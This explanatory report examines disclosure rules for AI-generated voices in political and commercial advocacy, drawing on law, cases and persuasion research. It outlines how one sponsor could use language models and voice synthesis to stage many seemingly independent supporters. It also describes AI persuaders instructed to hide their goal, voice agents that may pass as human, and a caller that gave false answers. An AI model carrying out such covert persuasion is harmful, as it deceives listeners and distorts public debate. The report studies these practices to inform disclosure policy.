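# Disclosure rules for AI-generated voices used in advocacy and persuasion

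## What are synthetic voice endorsements, and where do they appear?

A synthetic voice endorsement is a message of support for a product, candidate or cause, spoken in an AI-generated voice. It can be a testimonial in an advertisement, a guest's remark on a podcast, or a telephone call in which the caller answers questions. A common legal response is a disclosure rule, which allows the message but requires someone to tell the audience a fact about it, such as that a machine made the voice or that a company paid for the message. In the United States, these rules are found in separate laws on advertising, elections, telephone calls and lobbying, many of which are older than the technology.

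A synthetic voice is any speech that an AI system generates, whether or not it resembles anyone. A cloned voice is a synthetic voice that imitates a particular real person. An invented voice sounds human but belongs to nobody. A voice agent is a system that holds live spoken conversations, usually by telephone, using either a cloned or an invented voice.

Suppose a drinks-industry group wants to defeat a bill that would put a deposit on bottles. Its agency produces forty short recordings in the voices of, among others, a shopkeeper worried about storage, a retired bus driver on a fixed income, and a nurse who already recycles. All forty voices are invented. The agency has borrowed nobody's likeness, and every factual statement about the bill might be accurate. The recordings are still deceptive because they give listeners the impression that forty people reached their views separately, when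 they all express the view of one sponsor. This report calls that impression "apparent independence".

Astroturfing, the practice of presenting a sponsored, organised campaign as the spontaneous support of ordinary people, is much older than AI. *Inauthentic Authenticity*, a research review by Alloing, Fournier and colleagues (2026), traces the word to Lloyd Bentsen, a US senator from Texas. In 1985, Bentsen reportedly received a pile of letters opposing his plan to raise taxes on alcohol, and remarked that a Texan could tell grass roots from AstroTurf, a brand of artificial grass. The liquor lobby may have produced all the letters, or citizens may have signed texts that the lobby drafted.

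Scholars define astroturfing in many ways. Alloing and colleagues identify two features: the campaign hides its author, and it emphasises its popular origin. The message need not be false. On their account, a group that poses as an individual and posts a genuine message is astroturfing, while a politician who spreads disinformation under his own name is not. They also distinguish the authenticity of the citizens on display from the sincerity of the organisation behind them. A hidden sponsor can use real volunteers, and a sponsor that identifies itself can still present invented people.

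### Why a rule against imitation misses invented supporters

Much recent lawmaking on AI voices focuses on cloned voices. The law firm Wiley's guide *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026) counts more than 30 US states with laws on AI-generated media in political advertising as of June 2026. The most common type requires a label on deepfakes, which are fabricated recordings of a person saying or doing something they never said or did. To apply such a rule, a court needs a real person to compare the recording with, and there is none in the bottle-deposit campaign.

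Broader wording helps only partly. Michigan's law generally requires disclaimers on AI-generated political content, but Jackson (2026) reports in *Questions over AI campaign parodies rise as regulations struggle to control it* that the law has been used only once, when a state Senate candidate sued over a false portrayal. An imitated candidate can notice, object and hire a lawyer. When the speaker is an invented bus driver, there is no real person to do this, and the listeners who were misled cannot easily find out.

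Scott Babwah Brennen, who directs the Center on Technology Policy at New York University, told Jackson that lawmakers should target deception regardless of whether it involves AI, Photoshop or an actor. That argument fits invented supporters well, because the drinks group could have hired forty actors to play people like the shopkeeper and the nurse, and AI mostly makes this cheaper and faster.

Some cloned voices convey real endorsements. Bobby Rush, a former congressman from Illinois whose voice had been weakened by throat cancer, endorsed the congressional candidate Jesse Jackson Jr. in an advertisement for the March 2026 primary. Rush begins in his natural voice, explains that he has asked the producers to use AI, and continues in an altered voice, according to The Daily Signal's *Artificial Intelligence Is Taking Over Political Campaigns*. A rule that treats every AI voice as a fake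 would apply to Rush's advertisement even though the endorsement is his own. A rule against imitation without consent would not cover the bus driver.

### How one script becomes many speakers

An agency that wants a position to seem widely held starts with a single brief that sets out the position, the facts to cite, and the kinds of people who should seem to hold it. A large language model, the type of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, turns the brief into separate scripts. The instructions for each script can specify an age, a job, a home town, a grievance and a few verbal habits. They can also forbid phrases the model has already used, so that the scripts share a conclusion but hardly any wording.

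Speech-synthesis software then reads each script aloud in a voice the producer picks from a catalogue. Higher Ground Labs' *AI Audio Generation for Political Campaigns*, a guide for campaign staff, recommends the voice library of ElevenLabs, a speech-synthesis company, for making voiceovers that vary by gender, demographic and qualities such as "gravitas". It suggests making several versions to test which one works best. But a sponsor could use the same recordings to start an astroturf campaign by releasing them all at once under different names. Cloning a real person's voice also requires a recording of that person, but only a few seconds long, according to *AI Stokes Concerns Among Political Voiceover Talent* in the trade magazine Campaigns & Elections.

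The channel affects how listeners encounter the speaker. In a podcast clip, two invented voices can interview each other, so the listener seems to be overhearing a conversation. A testimonial voiceover runs over film of a kitchen or a shop. A radio spot has no picture, so no odd-looking hand or mouth can reveal that the speaker is synthetic. If the agency spreads the clips across several accounts, shows and stations, hardly anyone hears more than two or three, and listeners have little chance to notice how closely they agree.

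Live calls can't be fully scripted because the campaign doesn't know what the voter will say. The voice agent usually transcribes the voter's words and passes the text to a language model, along with the campaign's instructions and whatever it knows about that voter. The model drafts a reply and the synthesis software speaks it, ideally within the length of an ordinary pause. Some newer systems process and produce speech directly, without converting it to text. In both designs, the campaign supplies a list of positions and limits instead of a full script, so every call can be different. This makes a live campaign harder to document afterwards than one that uses forty recordings, unless someone keeps records of the calls.

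### What 100,000 calls cost

Published prices are scarce, and the clearest comparison comes from Shankaran, the founder of CallSphere, which sells voice agents. He estimates that a four-minute polling call costs about $0.40 with AI and $7 to $12 with a human caller. At those prices, 100,000 calls would cost $40,000 with AI and $700,000 to $1.2 million with paid staff.

The sum rests on four assumptions: each of the 100,000 calls reaches a person who stays on for four minutes, a persuasion call costs the same as a poll, the $0.40 covers the telephone line as well as the software, and nobody pays for set-up, telephone numbers, legal advice or collecting consent.

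The vendor has an incentive to quote a high price for human callers. The calls total 400,000 minutes, or about 6,667 hours, so $7 to $12 a call comes to $105 to $180 per hour of conversation. That is far more than a caller is likely to earn, though it presumably also covers dialling, unanswered calls, supervision and profit. As an illustration, a caller who cost $25 an hour in total and spent 20 minutes of each hour in conversation would complete five calls an hour at $5 each, and the whole job would cost $500,000. Even if the caller could talk for the full hour, the job would cost about $167,000, four times as much as using the voice agent.

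Hang-ups reduce the machine's cost advantage. Suppose nineteen in twenty people hang up immediately and each abandoned call costs two cents, again an assumed figure. Reaching 100,000 full conversations then takes two million calls, and the total cost roughly doubles to $78,000, which is still less than half the lowest estimate for human callers.

Speed may matter to a campaign as much as money. Shankaran says the system can run more than 1,000 calls at once. At 1,000, it would finish 100,000 calls in 6 hours and 40 minutes. A hundred people each making five calls an hour would need 200 hours, or five working weeks.

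### Calls from "Ashley" and from Indian politicians

Ashley, the first well-known political voice agent, telephoned thousands of voters in Pennsylvania over a weekend in December 2023 for Shamaine Daniels, a Democrat running for Congress. Tong and Coster (2023) report in *Meet Ashley, the world's first AI-powered political campaign caller* that the system used no recorded answers, tailored each conversation to the voter's profile and could speak more than 20 languages. Civox, the company that built it, gave it a robotic-sounding voice and had it disclose that it was an AI, though the company believed that no law required either. According to *A Democratic campaign deploys the first synthetic AI caller*, the calls opened with "My name is Ashley, and I'm an artificial intelligence volunteer" and then named the Daniels campaign.

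One man who took a call told Tong and Coster that he knew instantly the caller wasn't human and liked that it didn't try to fool him. Swenson reports in *Congressional candidate's voter outreach tool is latest AI experiment* that when a reporter tested the system, it answered accurately about the candidate's positions but gave false information once the conversation went off topic.

Civox's chief executive, Ilya Mouzykantskii, forecast tens of thousands of calls a day by the end of 2023 and six-figure daily totals soon after. When Matthew Diemer, another Democratic candidate for Congress, tried the technology in Ohio in 2024, it placed almost 1,000 calls in five minutes. The Star's *The year of the AI election that wasn't* (2024) reports that nearly everyone hung up within seconds. Mouzykantskii had also predicted that other firms would build callers that sounded nearly human and did not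 disclose what they were. The concealed call that made news that winter used a cruder technique. Voters in New Hampshire received a robocall that imitated Joe Biden's voice and urged them not to vote in the primary, as The Nation (2024) reported.

Cloned voices were used on a much larger scale in India's 2024 general election. In May 2024, Wired reported that parties and candidates had placed more than 50 million calls with cloned voices in the two months before voting began in April. The figure came from a large Indian business-messaging operator, which is itself part of the industry, though it is hard to see who else could have supplied it. Many of the voices belonged to politicians who had approved the cloning. These politicians were not inventing supporters, but a voter could still wrongly believe that the candidate had called in person, and disclosing that the voice was AI-generated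 would correct that belief.

Podcasts show how much synthetic speech a company can produce when no live listener is on the line. In September 2025, The Hollywood Reporter profiled Inception Point AI, a start-up that makes advertising-supported entertainment and information podcasts. By the company's own figures, it has about 5,000 shows under invented hosts and produces some 3,000 new episodes a week, each costing a dollar or less. The profile describes no astroturfing, but it suggests that recording costs would not be much of an obstacle for a sponsor who wanted a few hundred invented talk-show guests.

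### AI voices in the 2026 midterms

Campaign spending on AI-made advertisements in the United States rose from almost nothing to more than $100 million in one election cycle. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, published its first count in *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (May 2026) and a fuller one in *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (September 2026). *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) reports the October count, and *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) gives a post-election total from Poynter, a journalism institute.

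| Date | AI ads found | Spending | Share of ads with no AI disclaimer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 28, 2026 | 33 | $19.7 million | not given | Wesleyan Media Project |
| September 4, 2026 | 164 | just under $80 million | 69% | Wesleyan Media Project |
| October 11, 2026 | 220 | over $137 million | 73% | Greenwood |
| November 12, 2026 | not given | $187 million | not given | Deck |

Wesleyan found less than $50,000 in spending on AI-made ads for the whole 2024 cycle. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Republican advertisers accounted for 81 percent of the ads in the October count and 88 percent of the spending.

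These figures count advertisements with any AI in them, and they are a poor measure of fake endorsements. Rogelberg notes that the AI content may be as minor as a generated handshake used in place of stock footage. The Wesleyan Media Project covers broadcast television, streaming television and digital advertising, but not telephone calls. Its staff follow news reports, search for ads that carry an AI disclaimer, and watch for AI visuals and deepfakes. They would probably miss an invented voice over ordinary film. Labelled ads are also the easiest to find, so the true share of AI ads without a label is probably higher than 73 percent.

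Most of the voices that reporters identified are clones of politicians. Campaigns & Elections' *Consultants Reckon With the Rise of the 'Deep-Not-So-Fake'* lists an ad for the mortgage company Fannie Mae that used Donald Trump's voice with the administration's permission, a Republican video of a synthetic Chuck Schumer, and a mock radio ad in the voice of Massachusetts governor Maura Healey. In the Schumer video, the clone speaks a line that the real Schumer had given to a news outlet. The video was made without his permission and carried the label "AI GENERATED" in a corner. In Michigan, Jackson reports, one ad has several AI voices say "Vote for Cox" in turn. The voices parody real Republican candidates and insiders, and the joke is a pun on the candidate's name.

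Invented supporters are harder to find. Campaigns may rarely have used them, or nobody may have caught them. The Wesleyan releases cannot show which, because they do not sort ads by type of voice. In 2025 ad makers mostly kept AI voiceovers to rough cuts and demos, according to Campaigns & Elections. *Synthetic Voices, Real Voters*, a guide the National Democratic Institute wrote for election observers after the 2024 elections, found no systematic AI operation that had swung an outcome. Neither observation rules out the use of invented supporters in small, local or commercial campaigns, where fewer people are looking.

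Evidence of voice agents in the midterms is similarly thin. In April 2026 a Republican operative told Axios, in *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026), that AI agents that phone voters to persuade them were still "on the horizon". XPR Media's press release *Political Agentic AI Service Automated Election Campaign Staff Fundraising GOTV* advertises up to one million outbound calls a day, but this is the vendor's own claim about capacity. In August the conservative group Club for Growth asked the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephone calls, to let political callers use AI voices on cellphones without prior consent. Token Runner's *Robocalls Before the Midterms* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying the commission had "zero plans" to act. Campaigns did adopt text bots. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms* (2026) describes bots that talk like a candidate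 and exchange personalised texts with thousands of voters at once.

### What a rule can reveal, and who can be made to reveal it

Ashley's first sentence disclosed two facts, that the caller was an AI and that it worked for Daniels. A law can require disclosure of either fact without the other. Four kinds of disclosure recur in the rules on advertising, elections and calls, and the bottle-deposit campaign shows how much each would leave unaddressed.

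| Disclosure | What it covers | Possible wording | What a listener could still believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-origin | An AI system generated the voice or message | "This voice is AI-generated" | A real bus driver wrote the words and had software read them |
| Sponsor | Who paid for or controls the message | "Paid for by the drinks industry" | The group went out and found a real bus driver who agrees |
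| Connection | The tie, such as payment, between the speaker and the party that gains | "The sponsor created this speaker" | The other thirty-nine speakers are independent |
| Purpose | The message is meant to persuade, and of what | "This call asks you to oppose the bottle bill" | The caller is a neighbour with a strong opinion |

The belief in the first row is reasonable because that is what happened with Bobby Rush. Connection disclosure is awkward to apply to an invented speaker, such as a fictional bus driver, because it assumes a real person who has received something. Purpose disclosure matters most for voice agents, which can begin with a survey and switch to a sales pitch ten questions later.

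A rule also has to specify who must make the disclosure. A human endorser can bear that duty personally, but an invented voice has no human endorser. A voice agent can recite a disclosure at the start of a call, but only if a company or campaign programs it to. The sponsor knows all four facts but has the strongest reason to hide them, and a regulator may be unable to find the sponsor if the clips reach the public through an agency and a series of new accounts.

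The voice provider, the company whose software generates the speech, knows the audio is synthetic and can build a notice or a hidden mark into it. Civox did something similar when it chose a robotic voice and an opening declaration for Ashley. A provider that sells speech by the minute to anyone may not know what the recordings are for, so it can disclose that a voice is AI-generated more easily than it can disclose who sponsored the message.

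Broadcasters and platforms distribute the finished recordings. A broadcaster knows who bought the airtime and can insist on a sponsor's name, but it may be unable to tell how the agency made the recording. A social media or podcast platform can see which accounts upload from the same place, pay with the same card or post within the same minute, which no single listener can. It could notice that the shopkeeper, the nurse and the bus driver were all uploaded together, but a duty to label AI audio would not require it to check.

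## How much do AI voices and apparent independent support persuade?

Synthetic voices can persuade in two ways, which researchers have studied almost entirely separately. A single AI speaker may change a listener's mind by what it says. A group of speakers can also persuade by agreeing with each other, because people treat agreement among strangers as evidence. The bottle-deposit campaign depends mostly on that agreement, so none of its forty speakers has to be especially convincing.

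### What one AI speaker can do

In *The Sound of Persuasion*, researchers at Brigham Young University had 4,300 people hold live phone conversations with AI agents that tried to change their views on an assigned political topic. The researchers gave every agent the same prompt and randomly assigned it a male or female voice. Human canvassers can't be used to isolate the effect of voice this way, because men and women also tend to argue differently. Overall, male and female voices were equally persuasive, but taking positions that clashed with gender stereotypes made female voices less persuasive and had no such effect on male voices.

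The abstract of *Gender, Political Persuasion, and Generative AI*, which also accompanies Preece's conference version, does not report the calls' average effect on people. The experiment therefore helps a sponsor choose a voice but leaves open how much an AI phone call persuades.

The evidence on voiceovers comes from a commercial test. Grow Progress' *Case Study* describes two Democratic ads that the message-testing firm tested with the agency Trilogy Interactive, apparently in August 2023. Each ad used the same video with four different voiceovers, by a human man, a human woman, an AI man and an AI woman. In the ad on drug prices, the AI man and the human woman each raised support for voting Democratic by 9 points compared with a non-political ad, while the human man raised it by 7 points and the AI woman by 1. In the ad on abortion, the effects of the four versions ranged from minus 3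 to plus 4 points, and most were indistinguishable from noise.

The firm sells such tests and gives no sample sizes. Each ad had only one recording of each voice type, so the female AI voice's poor score on drug prices may be due to a single flat reading. The test supports little more than the conclusion that an AI voice from 2023 could sometimes match a human one in a short ad.

Experiments with typed conversation are much larger. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (December 2025), ran three of them with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, chatted with a model that argued for it, and rated it again. The chats lasted nine minutes on average. People who talked to a March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved 11.8 points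 further towards its position than people who had no persuasive conversation. GPT-4.5 moved people 10.5 points, and Grok-3 moved them 9.1.

Some participants read a 200-word message written by a model instead of talking to it. The message shifted their views by 6.1 points when GPT-4o wrote it and 6.9 points when GPT-4.5 did, and conversation added about 3 more points with either model. A voice agent can hold this kind of conversation, while a recorded testimonial is more like the written message.

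Telling a model to supply information and evidence made it 2.3 points more persuasive than telling it only to be persuasive, while giving it personal details about the participant added just 0.4 points on average and never more than 1. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that a version combining all the researchers' techniques moved opinions by 16 points on average and by 26 among people who had initially disagreed. That version was also less accurate. A sponsor would not need a leading laboratory's model to try this. In the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), one of the researchers says that small, widely available models can be trained to persuade as well as huge proprietary ones.

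Opinions about well-known politicians are harder to shift. Vargiu and Nai describe an experiment that Hause Lin and colleagues published the same month, in which more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model arguing for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. Support for the favoured candidate rose by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale. The model was more persuasive when it discussed policy rather than personality, and it moved opponents more than existing supporters. When the same team tested persuasion on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, the effects reached double digits. Most people have probably heard far less about psychedelics policy, or a bottle-deposit bill, than about Trump, and obscure measures like these are natural targets for astroturfing.

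### AI against professional persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders by randomly matching participants with one or the other, without telling them which. The humans included online workers, the top tenth of a persuasion tournament, canvassers from a British fundraising firm, and elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Some debaters later returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their place.

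| Human persuaders | Attitude shift, in points, compared with a neutral chat | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Most of the AI's lead seems to come from volume. It wrote 294-word replies almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. Persuaders who made more claims, whether human or AI, tended to be more persuasive. The accuracy of the claims made little difference, and participants mostly could not tell which ones were false.

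Advocacy campaigns often want people to act, such as by signing a petition or writing to a legislator, but changing people's attitudes does not reliably change what they do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, found no correlation between an AI conversation's effect on attitudes and its effect on behaviour. In one of their studies, a strategy of giving information about the issue was among the best at changing attitudes and the worst at changing behaviour.

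A different script can persuade people to act. In the last of the experiments by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI concentrated on what a donation would achieve. It raised the average gift by about 21 pence compared with a neutral chat, about three times the 7 pence increase achieved by canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity. However, giving away part of a £1 bonus is a small sacrifice.

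### Speech slows the AI down

Telephone calls would probably reduce the AI's lead over people. A 294-word reply takes nearly two minutes at an ordinary speaking pace of about 150 words a minute, and few people would listen that long without interrupting. In the text experiments, the AI made roughly one checkable claim every 50 words. If it spoke for half of a four-minute call, it would have time for about 300 words and six claims, half as many claims as the restricted AI made when it only tied with the coached debaters.

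The debaters also typed only about 34 words a minute, less than a quarter of a normal speaking pace, so speaking instead of typing would help a human caller and remove the AI's speed advantage. On this reasoning, a voice agent would persuade about as well as a competent human caller. A campaign would still have reason to use the agent if its calls cost $0.40 each and a human caller's cost several dollars.

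Speech may have advantages that this calculation leaves out. A voice can suggest the speaker's age, region and class, and a tired or worried tone may make a story more believable. However, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite recent work in which video had only a small advantage over text in political messages, and attentive, non-judgmental listening did not make video conversations more persuasive. Listeners may also respond differently if they notice that the voice is synthetic.

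No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to either hear or read the same AI persuader. The closest comparison is Jain and Wang (2026), *Voice-based debate with an AI adversary is associated with increased divergent ideation*, which analysed 957 debates between university students and an AI opponent. The spoken debates were wordier and more repetitive than the typed ones, and the students who spoke explored a wider range of ideas. Talking more may help people think of objections to a sales pitch, or may lead them to talk themselves into agreeing with it, but the study did not test persuasion, so it can't show which.

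### Why several speakers count for more than one

In the 1980s, the psychologists Stephen Harkins and Richard Petty tested the effect of the number of speakers separately from the number of arguments. Three speakers who each gave a different argument persuaded students more than either one speaker who gave all three arguments or three speakers who repeated a single argument. Harkins and Petty proposed that listeners pay fresh attention each time a new person begins. Extra speakers therefore help a strong case but can hurt a weak one, because people notice the weakness.

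In experiments published in 1987, Harkins and Petty told some students that the speakers had worked together as a committee, and the advantage of having several speakers disappeared. Students had apparently assumed that separate people drew on separate knowledge. An agency that orders forty scripts with different reasons, jobs and home towns recreates the conditions in which that advantage was greatest, but the scripts don't draw on separate knowledge.

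People reasonably give independent agreement extra weight, and probability theory shows how much it deserves. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is its probability if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Multiplying the odds of the claim by that ratio gives the new odds. Suppose a listener thinks a shopkeeper has a 60 percent chance of complaining if the bottle bill would harm small shops and a 40 percent chance if it would not. One complaint then has a likelihood ratio of 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 1.5. If the listener began with even odds, the complaint raises the probability of harm from 50 to 60 percent.

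Ten shopkeepers who made up their minds separately justify multiplying by 1.5 ten times:

1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58

If the ten complaints are independent, the odds that the bill harms shops are 58 to 1, a probability of about 98 percent. But if one sponsor scripted all ten, the other nine were certain to follow the first whether or not the bill harms shops. Each of those nine has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the odds stay at 1.5 to 1, a probability of 60 percent. Treating the scripted complaints as independent overstates the odds by a factor of about 38.

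The recordings justify a figure of at most 1.5. The drinks group would probably have paid for the campaign whatever the bill's effect on shops, in which case the recordings are no evidence about that effect. Real people are rarely fully independent either, so ten actual shopkeepers who had all read the same trade newsletter would justify a figure between 1.5 and 58.

### Do people discount repeated claims from one source?

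*The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019) tested whether people make this adjustment. In each of five experiments, 240 Americans read short texts and rated their agreement with a conclusion from 0 to 100. A comparison group read one text in favour and one against. The other groups read four in favour and one against. The four favourable texts cited four different sources for some of these readers and the same source for the rest. The figures show how much higher each group's agreement was than the comparison group's.

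| What participants read | Four different sources | One source cited four times |
|---|---|---|
| News articles on Japan's economy | +15 | +13 |
| Student essays on a Swedish tax policy | +12 | +11 |
| News articles, with sources recalled before the rating | +14 | +11 |
| News articles, among people who had said different sources were more believable | +20 | +14 |
| News articles on a bear at a school | +23 | +4 |

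In the first four rows, the difference between the columns is not statistically significant. Participants could usually identify the sources they had seen, so inattention does not explain this. Extra information does not explain it either, at least in the essay experiment, where every favourable essay contained the same six facts. The fourth row is the most surprising, because these participants had just said that a shared source was less convincing, yet they gave it much the same weight. However, that row covers only about half of the experiment's participants, and a sample of that size could easily miss a real difference of 6 points. A partial discount did appear in the third experiment when the researchers dropped the most extreme ratings.

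People gave much less weight to repeated reports of the bear when the reports shared one source. When four articles quote the one student who saw the bear, readers can easily tell that there is only one witness. Forecasts about an economy or a tax are harder to check, and four writers who choose the same expert may seem to have vetted him. A claim about how a bottle bill would affect small shops seems closer to these forecasts than to a bear sighting.

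That vetting may also explain why Harkins and Petty's students discounted agreement that wasn't independent, when most of Yousif and colleagues' participants did not. The students were told that the speakers had worked together, while the later participants saw separate writers who might each have had a good reason to trust the source. Invented speakers cannot vet anything, so a listener who knew they were invented would not have that reason to count them separately. In a real astroturf campaign, the listener doesn't know. Yousif and colleagues printed the shared source's name on the page, but the drinks group's agency hides it, so even a perfectly logical listener would count forty separate people.

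Repeating the same source increases persuasion only up to a point. In *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus* (2025), Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues showed people mock social media posts about genetically modified crops. Participants first saw one post on each side, then three batches of three posts, all on one side. After the first batch, confidence rose by similar amounts whether the posts cited different experts or kept citing the same one. After that, confidence kept rising with new experts but levelled off with the repeated one. A second experiment, using posts against the crops, had similar results. The final analyses included only 132 and 146 participants, but the findings suggest that once an audience has heard a speaker a few times, a sponsor has an incentive to invent another speaker rather than replay the same one.

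### Fake comments and a second AI speaker

Experiments on astroturfing have mostly used written comments. Thomas Zerback, Florian Töpfl and Maria Knöpfle created mock Facebook previews of news stories about the poisoning of the former Russian agent Sergei Skripal, the 2016 US election and chemical attacks in Syria. Under each preview they placed two comments, written as if by ordinary users, that cast doubt on the involvement of Russia or, in the stories about Syria, of the Syrian government, Russia's ally. The two comments shifted readers' opinions and made them less certain, according to EU vs Disinfo, a European Union project that tracks Russian disinformation. The researchers had used the project's archive to write the comments.

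The researchers also tried three kinds of advance warning. A general alert and a rebuttal of arguments that weren't in the comments both did little. Rebutting the exact argument beforehand worked, but the protection was gone two weeks later. A companion study by Zerback and Töpfl, summarised in the University of Passau's *The biasing effects of political astroturfing comments on public opinion perceptions*, found that a few such comments also changed readers' beliefs about public opinion. A sponsor may care more about this effect, since a legislator who thinks voters oppose a bill may drop it even if her own view of it hasn't changed.

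These experiments compare fake comments with no comments, so unlike Harkins and Petty's design, they cannot separate the effect of hearing from two seemingly independent people from the effect of the arguments those people made.

*When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) tested something closer to a conversation among AI speakers. One AI agent tried to change participants' eating habits while a second, playing another listener, was either persuaded or resisted. In versions that began with an icebreaker, participants' attitudes changed more when the second agent was persuaded than when it resisted. Compared with having no second agent, a persuaded agent did not produce significantly more change, but a resistant one produced significantly less. A sponsor may therefore gain more from leaving out sceptics than from staging a convert, as a scripted podcast could do by having every guest agree.

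No published experiment appears to have tested whether many synthetic voices persuade listeners more than one does. In such a test, some listeners would hear a set of arguments from one voice, and others would hear the same arguments from ten. A third group would hear the ten voices and be told that one sponsor had written everything. For now, the case that more synthetic voices persuade more rests on studies of written texts and human speakers, and on the inference that listeners treat a convincing synthetic voice as a person.

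### How long the effects last

In two experiments, most of the change in attitudes faded within a month. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that 36 to 42 percent of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained one month after their first experiment. In the experiment by Lin and colleagues, about a third of the effect remained after a month.

In the longest follow-up, in September 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted their participants again, and 2,782 people from the attitude studies answered, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The difference in charitable giving had also disappeared after about four and a half months.

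Timing therefore matters greatly to a campaign. A conversation in the week before a vote may keep most of its effect until people decide, while one held the previous spring would have little effect left. Calls and clips are cheap enough that a campaign can reach the same person repeatedly, but no one yet knows whether the effects of repeated AI conversations add up or whether the repetition merely annoys people.

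### What happens when people can hang up

Nearly all of these results come from paid volunteers who had agreed to read or talk. In the comparison with expert persuaders, the typical conversation on a political issue lasted 14 minutes. Voters who get a campaign call have not agreed to talk, and most of those who answered Matthew Diemer's AI calls in Ohio hung up within seconds. According to the University of Oxford's summary, real-world effects may depend on whether people are willing to hold long, demanding conversations about politics.

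Hang-ups would reduce a voice agent's average effect. If an agent matched the 12.9-point text result, which nobody has shown, but 95% of people hung up at once, the average effect across everyone who answered would be about 0.6 points. If that effect then faded as the text effects did, less than a tenth of a point would remain after several months. People who stay on the line may also be unusually interested, lonely or polite, so the result for them may not apply to anyone else.

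Vargiu and Nai estimate that political advertising realistically shifts vote choice by less than one percentage point. That is a useful comparison, but the AI experiments mostly measured agreement on a 100-point scale. An average gain of 3 points on that scale can mean that many people became slightly warmer towards a candidate and hardly anyone switched sides. It does not mean that 3 percent of voters changed their vote. Participants in these experiments also usually heard only one side, while voters in a campaign hear competing messages.

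Recorded testimonials in radio spots or podcast clips avoid the problem of people hanging up because they require no response, but they can still go unheard if people aren't paying attention. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues point out that digital messages differ far more in how many people see them than in how persuasive each one is. By that reasoning, the main benefit of making forty cheap recordings may be more chances to reach someone.

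Public disapproval could also hold campaigns back. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom to judge a description of a campaign making contact through either a human or an AI chatbot. People found the AI version less acceptable and more threatening to their freedom, and they thought worse of the organisation behind it. Of the six outcomes, only stated willingness to take part showed no consistent AI penalty across both countries. Respondents knew which version they were judging, so a sponsor whose invented supporters pass as human avoids the penalty unless someone finds out.

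Evidence from outside the laboratory is scarce and concerns text, not voices. *Social bots spoil activist sentiment without eroding engagement* matched social media users who interacted with probable bots during protests by the climate group Extinction Rebellion with similar users who did not. After contact with a bot, supporters of the protests and neutral users posted in a more negative tone, while opponents' tone did not change. The change was largest among neutral users, which fits the experiments, where people without a firm view were also the easiest to influence. However, contact with bots was not randomly assigned, so the two groups may have differed in ways that the matching missed, and a more negative post does not necessarily mean a changed opinion.

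## Does disclosure change how people respond?

In the most direct test so far, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) found that telling people they were talking to an AI made almost no difference to how much it persuaded them, but telling them the AI's goal halved its effect. They ran the test, reported in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, in late July 2026, a week before the European Union began requiring chatbot providers to tell users that they are dealing with an AI.

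The researchers asked 1,500 UK adults to rate one of 60 policies from 0 to 100, hold a typed conversation with a chatbot that argued for it, and rate the policy again. They presented every conversation as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy and varied only the disclosure. The chatbot had no information about which disclosure a participant had seen. It followed a prompt from the experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, which instructed it to persuade with facts and evidence and not to reveal that goal.

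| Group | What participants saw | Average rise in support, in points | Share who said afterwards that they had talked with an AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | A plain chat window | 12.6 | 98% |
| AI label | A card stating that the partner was an AI chatbot, and a banner repeating this throughout | 13.1 | 99% |
| AI label and purpose | The same card with the position the chatbot would argue for, its instructions and its orders to hide its goal, and a banner stating that it was instructed to change their opinion | 6.3 | 99% |

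A noisy experiment can easily miss a real effect, so failing to detect a difference between the first two groups would not prove that the label did nothing. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore used an equivalence test. Before collecting data, they decided to call the groups practically equivalent only if they could rule out an effect larger than 3.7 points in either direction. After they adjusted for people's starting views, the estimated effect of the label was 0.06 points, with a 90% confidence interval from −1.97 to 2.08. The whole interval lies inside the limits, so the groups count as practically equivalent. The label may have reduced the chatbot's effect of about 12 points by a point or two, but probably no more.

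Adding the purpose disclosure cut the rise in support by 6.8 points compared with the label alone, and the estimated effect was in the same direction for all 60 issues. People who saw the purpose disclosure kept talking, writing slightly more messages than the group with no disclosure. They argued back more but were not significantly angrier. About 15.5% used a phrase of open disagreement such as "not convinced", compared with 7 to 8% in the other groups.

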